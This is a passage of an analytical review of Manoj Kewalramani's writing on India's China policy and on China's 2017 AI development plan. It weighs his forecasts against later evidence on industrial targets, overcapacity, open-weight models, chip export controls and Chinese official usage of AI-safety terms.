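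On the border, he wants India to recover the patrolling rights it lost in 2020 and to refuse to accept the changed situation as normal. He sees little sign that China's leaders want to settle the boundary, since the dispute lets them put pressure on India. He therefore argues that India should strengthen its deterrence and be ready to escalate if attacked. He also wants it to update the old border agreements, hold annual talks on the boundary and insist that the two sides exchange maps showing their claims. *Taming the Dragon* covers military reform in more detail. According to Yanamandra, it uses Chinese sources to describe the capabilities of China's armed forces, and it criticises the way India buys weapons and integrates its forces.

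Kewalramani cites Rajiv Gandhi's 1988 visit to Beijing as a precedent for talking during a standoff. Indian and Chinese soldiers were then facing each other at Sumdorong Chu in the eastern Himalayas, and they did not disengage until 1995, after the two governments had signed agreements to keep the peace. Kewalramani acknowledges that the world has changed a great deal since, and the gap in power now gives Beijing less reason to compromise.

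On trade, he favours "de-risking", or reducing dangerous dependence without cutting ties. India would keep buying Chinese components that help its exporters, but restrict subsidised goods in emerging technologies and sectors critical to security. For investment, he proposes a review body with published rules and deadlines. A narrow list of sectors would be closed to Chinese companies, and a second list would be open without case-by-case approval. He argues that "China having greater stakes in the Indian economy is strategically beneficial", provided Beijing cannot use those stakes to coerce India.

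*Taming the Dragon* sets out criteria for deciding which dependencies are dangerous, including how easily India could find a substitute, how much damage a cut-off would do, and whether the damage would spread. Yanamandra says the book applies these criteria to organic chemicals, machinery and electrical equipment, and finds that the risk varies from case to case. It recommends reducing exposure in low-value items such as spare parts and building domestic capacity in higher-value ones.

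Kewalramani wants India to deepen its partnerships with the United States and others without trying to calm Beijing's fears about them, because trying to do so would give China a veto. But he wants regular meetings between Indian and Chinese leaders, and more exchanges of students, scholars, journalists and tourists. He worries that India will not develop its own understanding of China if it blocks such contact and access to Chinese websites.

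The weakest point of the plan for investment may be its dependence on China's cooperation. India can open its market to Chinese capital, but that capital needs machines and skilled people to be useful, and India cannot make Beijing send them. In the 2024 paper, Kewalramani cites Hu Shisheng, a Chinese analyst who argued for restricting the transfer of industrial chains to India. Since then, Beijing has acted in much this way. In *Threading the Needle*, a paper for Carnegie India, Chadha (2026) reports that more than 300 Chinese engineers and technicians were recalled from Foxconn's Indian operations in 2025. China also held up exports of the heavy rare-earth magnets that Indian carmakers need. Supplies to four companies resumed after about six months, on condition that they did not send the magnets on to the United States or use them for military purposes.

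### Other Indian positions

Chadha instead asks what drives the Indian government's dealings with China. He draws on official statements and interviews with serving and retired officials and people in industry to rank four imperatives, from first to last: a stable border, economic needs, a new political understanding with Beijing, and pressure from changes in American foreign policy. The paper excludes domestic measures such as military modernisation and economic reform.

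Kewalramani puts these measures first. He regards bridging the gap in power as the key to any new arrangement, while Chadha concentrates on what India can pursue through talks. On the border, Chadha argues that relations could hardly have improved without the progress made there in 2024. Kewalramani agrees that disengagement had to come first, but he says that by making the border central to the relationship, New Delhi spread friction into trade, travel and everything else. He also counts the United States' rivalry with China among the basic causes of India's problem, whereas Chadha puts American policy last among the government's reasons for engaging Beijing.

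Events up to June 2026 give some support to both. Talks on the boundary have resumed, and the two governments have agreed to explore settling the easier sectors first. But Chadha estimates that each side still has 50,000 to 60,000 troops in forward areas, and the governments have not agreed on how to withdraw them. Kewalramani's doubts about a settlement have held up so far. In March 2026 India decided to let Chinese investors take non-controlling stakes without prior approval, a step towards his proposal. This doesn't show that he influenced the decision, because the government's own Economic Survey had recommended more Chinese investment three months before his paper appeared.

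Yanamandra compares *Taming the Dragon* with *Rising to the China Challenge*, a 2021 book by Gautam Bambawale and others that recommends "strategic patience". Both books put growth and domestic reform at the centre, but *Rising to the China Challenge* relies more on coalitions with democracies and countries that feel threatened by China. Kewalramani's book bases partnerships on shared interests and recommends working with China where interests coincide. Yanamandra treats the two books as complementary and makes no real criticism of either. Kewalramani disagrees more sharply with the Indian security analysts he cites in 2024, who see Chinese investment mainly as a threat and call the case for it "poor thought-craft".

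### What changed between 2021 and 2026

Kewalramani has consistently opposed a complete break with the Chinese economy. In 2021 he wanted to limit decoupling to critical sectors, and in 2024 he wanted to close only a narrow list of sectors to Chinese companies. He has also remained interested in how countries see one another. In *Smokeless War* he studied how the Chinese Communist Party tries to shape foreign opinion of China, and he later used Chinese opinion of India as a test of Indian policy.

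He now expects less from a united Western response to China. In 2021 he said on The Seen and the Unseen that the first Quad leaders' summit and statements by NATO and the G7 showed a shift against China, and he spoke of "circles of trust" for critical supplies. He addressed his 2023 advice to liberal democracies as a group. In 2026 the description of *Taming the Dragon* listed "the inward turn of the West" and Donald Trump's return to office among the complications for India's position.

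Some of this difference comes from writing for an Indian audience about Indian interests, but his view on investment also changed. In 2021 he talked mostly about reducing China's power to coerce others. By 2024 he also saw an advantage in giving Chinese companies something to lose in India.

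## Technology and AI in Kewalramani's research

Takshashila published Kewalramani's main study of artificial intelligence, the working paper *China's Quest for AI Leadership*, in October 2018, before any of his books came out. The paper assesses a government plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kewalramani doubted that the plan would work as intended, and there is now enough evidence to check several of his reasons.

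### The 2017 plan and its local versions

China's State Council issued the Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. Officials had been moving towards it for years, but Kewalramani thinks the victory of Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the South Korean grandmaster Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 did a lot to speed them up. A year later, the premier mentioned AI for the first time in his annual report to parliament.

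The plan treats AI as a set of technologies for the whole economy, with further uses in defence and public services. It separates "core" AI, which any industry can use, from the related sectors that apply it. The State Council wanted the core industry to be worth more than RMB 150 billion by 2020 and RMB 1 trillion by 2030, and related industries to be worth RMB 1 trillion and RMB 10 trillion by the same dates. Estimates of the whole AI industry in 2017 ranged from RMB 15 billion to RMB 34 billion, so even the 2020 core target required at least fourfold, and perhaps tenfold, growth in three years, which Kewalramani called "a rather tall order".

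By May 2018, at least 18 provinces, regions and municipalities had announced their own AI plans. The Qianzhan research institute added up the 2020 targets for core AI in 12 of these plans and got about RMB 429 billion, nearly three times the national target. Kewalramani's explanation is that local leaders are promoted for carrying out the central government's priorities, so they compete for Beijing's approval and money, and protect local companies while doing so. He took the total as a sign that China would end up with more AI capacity than it could use.

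The RMB 429 billion figure is good evidence about officials' incentives but weaker evidence of overcapacity, because it adds up announced targets, which officials can set without spending anything. MERICS, which Kewalramani quotes on the risk of overcapacity, also expected local enthusiasm to accelerate China's AI development "considerably".

### Four factors

Kewalramani organised the paper around four factors he thought would decide any country's success: technology and talent, research and rules, data, and a commercial ecosystem.

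Semiconductors were China's obvious weakness, as it made only about 16 per cent of those it used. In 2016 it imported $227 billion of integrated circuits, more than its imports of crude oil, iron ore and primary plastics combined. The government aimed to meet 40 per cent of the country's needs domestically by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025, partly by buying foreign companies and partnering with them. The strategy therefore depended on foreign goodwill, which trade disputes were already reducing.

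Kewalramani noted that estimates of AI talent varied widely but that everyone agreed there was a shortage. The People's Daily said China urgently needed more than 5 million AI professionals, while Tencent's research institute counted only about 300,000 researchers and practitioners worldwide. Kewalramani thought censorship and a walled-off internet would deter some of the foreigners China hoped to recruit.

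Chinese research was improving fast. Chinese authors made up 23 per cent of presenters at a leading American AI conference in 2017, up from 10 per cent in 2012. But China ranked only 34th in the world for the citation impact of its AI papers between 2011 and 2015. Kewalramani also described a black market in research, which he blamed on pressure to meet numerical targets. A new rule required government-funded scientists to submit their data for review before publishing in foreign journals, and he expected such controls to prolong the problem.

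Kewalramani was more cautious than the many people who thought data gave China an edge because it had about 800 million internet users and weak privacy protection. He argued that systems that serve the world need varied data, and that Chinese companies might struggle to collect it abroad if foreigners distrusted their links with the state.

In commerce, the Chinese state acts as regulator, investor, partner and customer at once. In November 2017 the science ministry named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek as national champions, assigning each a field and promising support. Kewalramani argued that guaranteed support makes companies tolerate poor results and keeps newcomers out, but he offered thin evidence, an accusation that iFlytek had used human interpreters to fake an automatic translation tool.

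### Robots as a preview

As an example of where this might lead, Kewalramani cited industrial robots, which the government had promoted in much the same way since 2015. It wanted China to produce 100,000 a year by 2020, and state media reported that manufacturers had reached that number in 2017. But domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese market, which had risen to 32.7 per cent in 2016, fell to 26.8 per cent in 2017. Kewalramani thought the AI industry could well go the same way, meeting its volume targets while losing market share at home to foreign competitors, although a single year's decline is weak evidence for this.

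He ended with three constraints. The first was "command innovation", his term for technology development driven by central targets and state money, which he expected to produce waste, overcapacity and products that could not compete globally. The second was Xi's techno-nationalism, a preference for self-sufficiency over efficiency and foreign partnership, while other governments were restricting technology transfers to China. The third was political control, which he thought would hold back innovation and deter foreign talent.

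### How the forecast has fared

Kewalramani was probably too cautious about the size of China's AI industry, although he did expect command innovation to be good at producing scale. Daily News' *Xi Calls For Equitable Global AI Governance* (2026) gives the official Chinese figure for core AI industries in 2025 as over RMB 1.2 trillion, which would pass the 2030 target five years early. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs puts "core smart economy industries" at at least RMB 1 trillion. The two labels may not cover the same companies, and a broader definition could account for part of the growth since 2017. The figures also don't show whether the industry met the 2020 target.

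His prediction of overcapacity proved correct. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), by his Takshashila colleagues Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, reports that companies had registered 820 large language models with China's internet regulator by early 2026. It also describes a price war among heavily funded developers and idle computing capacity at Chinese cloud providers. A few surviving developers have only recently pulled ahead.

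Kewalramani wrongly reasoned that overcapacity would lead to mediocre products that would not sell abroad. Kotasthane and colleagues point to solar panels and electric cars, where cheap capital also created far too many Chinese producers, who then became the world's default suppliers at prices nobody else could match. They think something similar has happened in AI. The 2018 paper hardly allows for the possibility that an industry can be wasteful at home and still strong abroad.

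The evidence on competitiveness comes mainly from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Chinese share of global usage rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent a year later, according to a study by OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, but Alibaba's Qwen also overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded open model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) notes that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, ranked first on certain global benchmarks, and that DeepSeek's V4 performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on many tasks.

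Developers have downloaded Qwen more than a billion times and built over 200,000 other models on it, according to Kotasthane and colleagues. It would probably not be so popular if it were as poor as Kewalramani expected.

His forecast looked sound for several years. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that five years after the plan, Chinese commentators were asking why the breakthroughs were not happening in China. Many Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's Llama. Of the Chinese companies that later succeeded, Alibaba was one of the champions named in 2017, but DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, were not. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. Kewalramani had feared that state favouritism would keep newcomers out. It did not stop DeepSeek and Moonshot, but their success is weak evidence for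 state planning.

### How much of the catch-up is China's own

Part of Kewalramani's forecast may still hold in a narrower form. He predicted limits on innovation as well as on sales, and Chinese developers might be selling good models that depend heavily on American work. After Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to Anthropic's Fable 5 on important coding benchmarks, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Kotasthane and colleagues list it, along with efficient design, among the reasons Chinese models cost so little to train.

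There is evidence that Chinese companies have both used the outputs of American AI models and made engineering advances of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of extracting outputs on a large scale, and Kotasthane and colleagues cite evidence that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has identified itself as Anthropic's Claude. This suggests that Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's outputs, although a model could also pick up the habit from text on the public web. Kotasthane and colleagues also credit DeepSeek with real engineering advances. Its models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only a fraction of the parameters for each query and cuts the cost of training and use. Chinese laboratories also save money by building on one another's published models.

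It is too early to tell whether distillation is the main explanation for Chinese developers' progress. It could not be if they kept pace with American models, or moved ahead of them, after losing access to them. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, estimates that Chinese models are six to nine months behind American ones, which is close but short of the lead the State Council wants by 2030.

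### Chips, money and control

Kewalramani was largely right about techno-nationalism and foreign restrictions. The United States cut off China's access to the most advanced AI chips, and Xi responded with more calls for self-reliance. At an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, he stressed the need for better domestic chips and software, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The same year, Takshashila Institution's *Juggernaut or Embers of a Dying Fire* noted that China still depended on foreign firms for advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and design software. In mid-2026, ETO was still highlighting Chinese reports of direct purchases of export-controlled processors.

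The restrictions did less damage than he expected, at least to the models. DeepSeek made its efficiency gains partly because it had to work with weaker Nvidia chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise argues that industry constraints and government policy have pushed Chinese developers to compete in other ways. Hardware may still limit how many users they can serve, since domestic chipmakers struggle to produce advanced chips in quantity.

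Kewalramani also thought China's debts would make it hard for the government to finance AI the way it had financed heavy industry. So far, government funding has continued. The state's third semiconductor fund raised $47.5 billion in 2024, and provincial governments offer vouchers covering 20 to 50 per cent of the cloud computing costs of training a model. But his warning may still prove right. The Takshashila Institution chapter reports that local governments' revenue fell from about 12 per cent of GDP in 2015 to 9 per cent in 2022, while their debts and responsibilities grew.

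Political control is harder to judge because it certainly continued, but its strength has varied. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) find that the balance between control and growth has moved in cycles since 2017, depending on how the leadership saw China's technology and economy. Kewalramani had described the same conflict, but he expected tightening control to hold back progress steadily. Chinese developers have produced competitive models despite the controls. Nobody can say how much better they would have done without them, or how many foreign researchers stayed away.

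Beijing could also restrict open-weight releases. Kotasthane and colleagues expect this to begin around late 2028, perhaps with delayed international versions or limited access to the most capable models. Chinese companies would then lose some of the foreign users who are now the best evidence against Kewalramani's forecast.

### What "safe" and "controllable" meant

The 2018 paper deals with safety only briefly. The State Council's plan calls for officials to "minimize risk, and ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". Kewalramani reads this as an extension of the choice between growth and stability that Chinese leaders have faced for decades. He thought their main worry at the time was that AI would put people out of work and cause unrest.

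Their other worry was losing political control. He cites the public apology of Zhang Yiming, founder of Toutiao, an app that used algorithms to choose news for each reader. Kewalramani thought the episode showed that the Party wanted algorithms to follow "core socialist values", and that this would hamper innovation. The paper also mentions early work on technical standards, liability and privacy. It does not discuss whether an AI system might act against its operators' intentions, a question central to much of today's AI safety research.

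Kewalramani's reading still explains a good deal. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The China Media Project warns against assuming that Chinese officials and Western researchers mean the same thing by AI safety.

Chinese officials' language about AI risk has broadened since 2018. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi spoke of "loss of control", which Arcesati calls his first known mention of that risk in relation to AI specifically. She is not sure that he meant what safety researchers mean by it. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to the forum, thinks Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and took it more seriously as the models approached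 the frontier. She adds that China still imposes only modest requirements on such models. Concerns about jobs and political order no longer fully explain what Chinese leaders say about AI risk, even if they still explain most of what the government does.

### Later writing on AI and technology

Kewalramani has published little specifically on AI safety, and the 2018 paper still seems to be his only long study of AI. He does not appear to have written a comparable study of DeepSeek or of India's AI summit in February 2026. The Takshashila Institution's main research on AI governance comes from a separate unit, its High-Tech Geopolitics Programme. Directories have listed "approaches to new technologies" among his interests, but his biography for *Taming the Dragon* does not mention them.

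His later comments on AI appear mostly in the newsletter, alongside many other subjects. The issue of 15 May 2025, *Xi Meets Leaders of Colombia & Chile* (2025), covers new guidelines on generative AI in schools as well as Xi's diplomatic meetings and the government's legislative agenda. When Xi addressed the Politburo on internet governance that November, Kewalramani called the speech "immensely important". Hu (2025) quotes those words in the magazine Bitter Winter, arguing that the Party now treats AI as a condition of its survival. The quotation does not show that Kewalramani shares this interpretation.

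*Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, a newsletter post by Kewalramani, covers a Chinese debate. One of the scholars, Tang, warns that companies control the main models and huge amounts of user data. Another, Song, says private companies want market-leading positions and are wary of governments jointly building a global governance system. Kewalramani finds some of their principles interesting but is deeply sceptical about putting them into practice, because institutions are fragmented and countries differ in their capabilities and needs. He finds it noteworthy that all three scholars want a framework centred on the United Nations.

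The Chinese government has since taken a somewhat different route. *Building global solidarity to advance AI for good* (He, 2025), a People's Daily commentary, presented that year's World AI Conference as a major step in advancing Xi's existing Global AI Governance Initiative. In 2025 China also proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which was established in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as independent of the UN system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing.

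Kewalramani does not seem to have published an assessment of WAICO. As with China's earlier initiatives, joining does not show that a government accepts Beijing's norms. The laws and standards that members adopt would be better evidence. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said in DigiChina's forum that she wants to see a broader range of countries join before she believes the organisation is gaining ground.

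Kewalramani's most recent advice on technology is for India. In his announcement of *Taming the Dragon*, he says that self-strengthening should guide technology policy as well as trade and defence. According to Yanamandra's review, the book supports technology partnerships with other countries, studies China's military drones, and argues that India needs offensive cyber operations for a strong defence because international cooperation in cyberspace is weak. Yanamandra mentions no proposals on AI. The book is a collective work, so Kewalramani may not have written the cyber chapter.

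Kewalramani's colleagues have made more specific proposals about AI than he has. Kotasthane and others recommend that India use cheap Chinese models without becoming dependent on either Chinese or American technology. They also recommend that India build its own strength in applications, industrial data and adapting models to particular fields. These proposals would fit Kewalramani's idea of using foreign technology to build domestic capacity.
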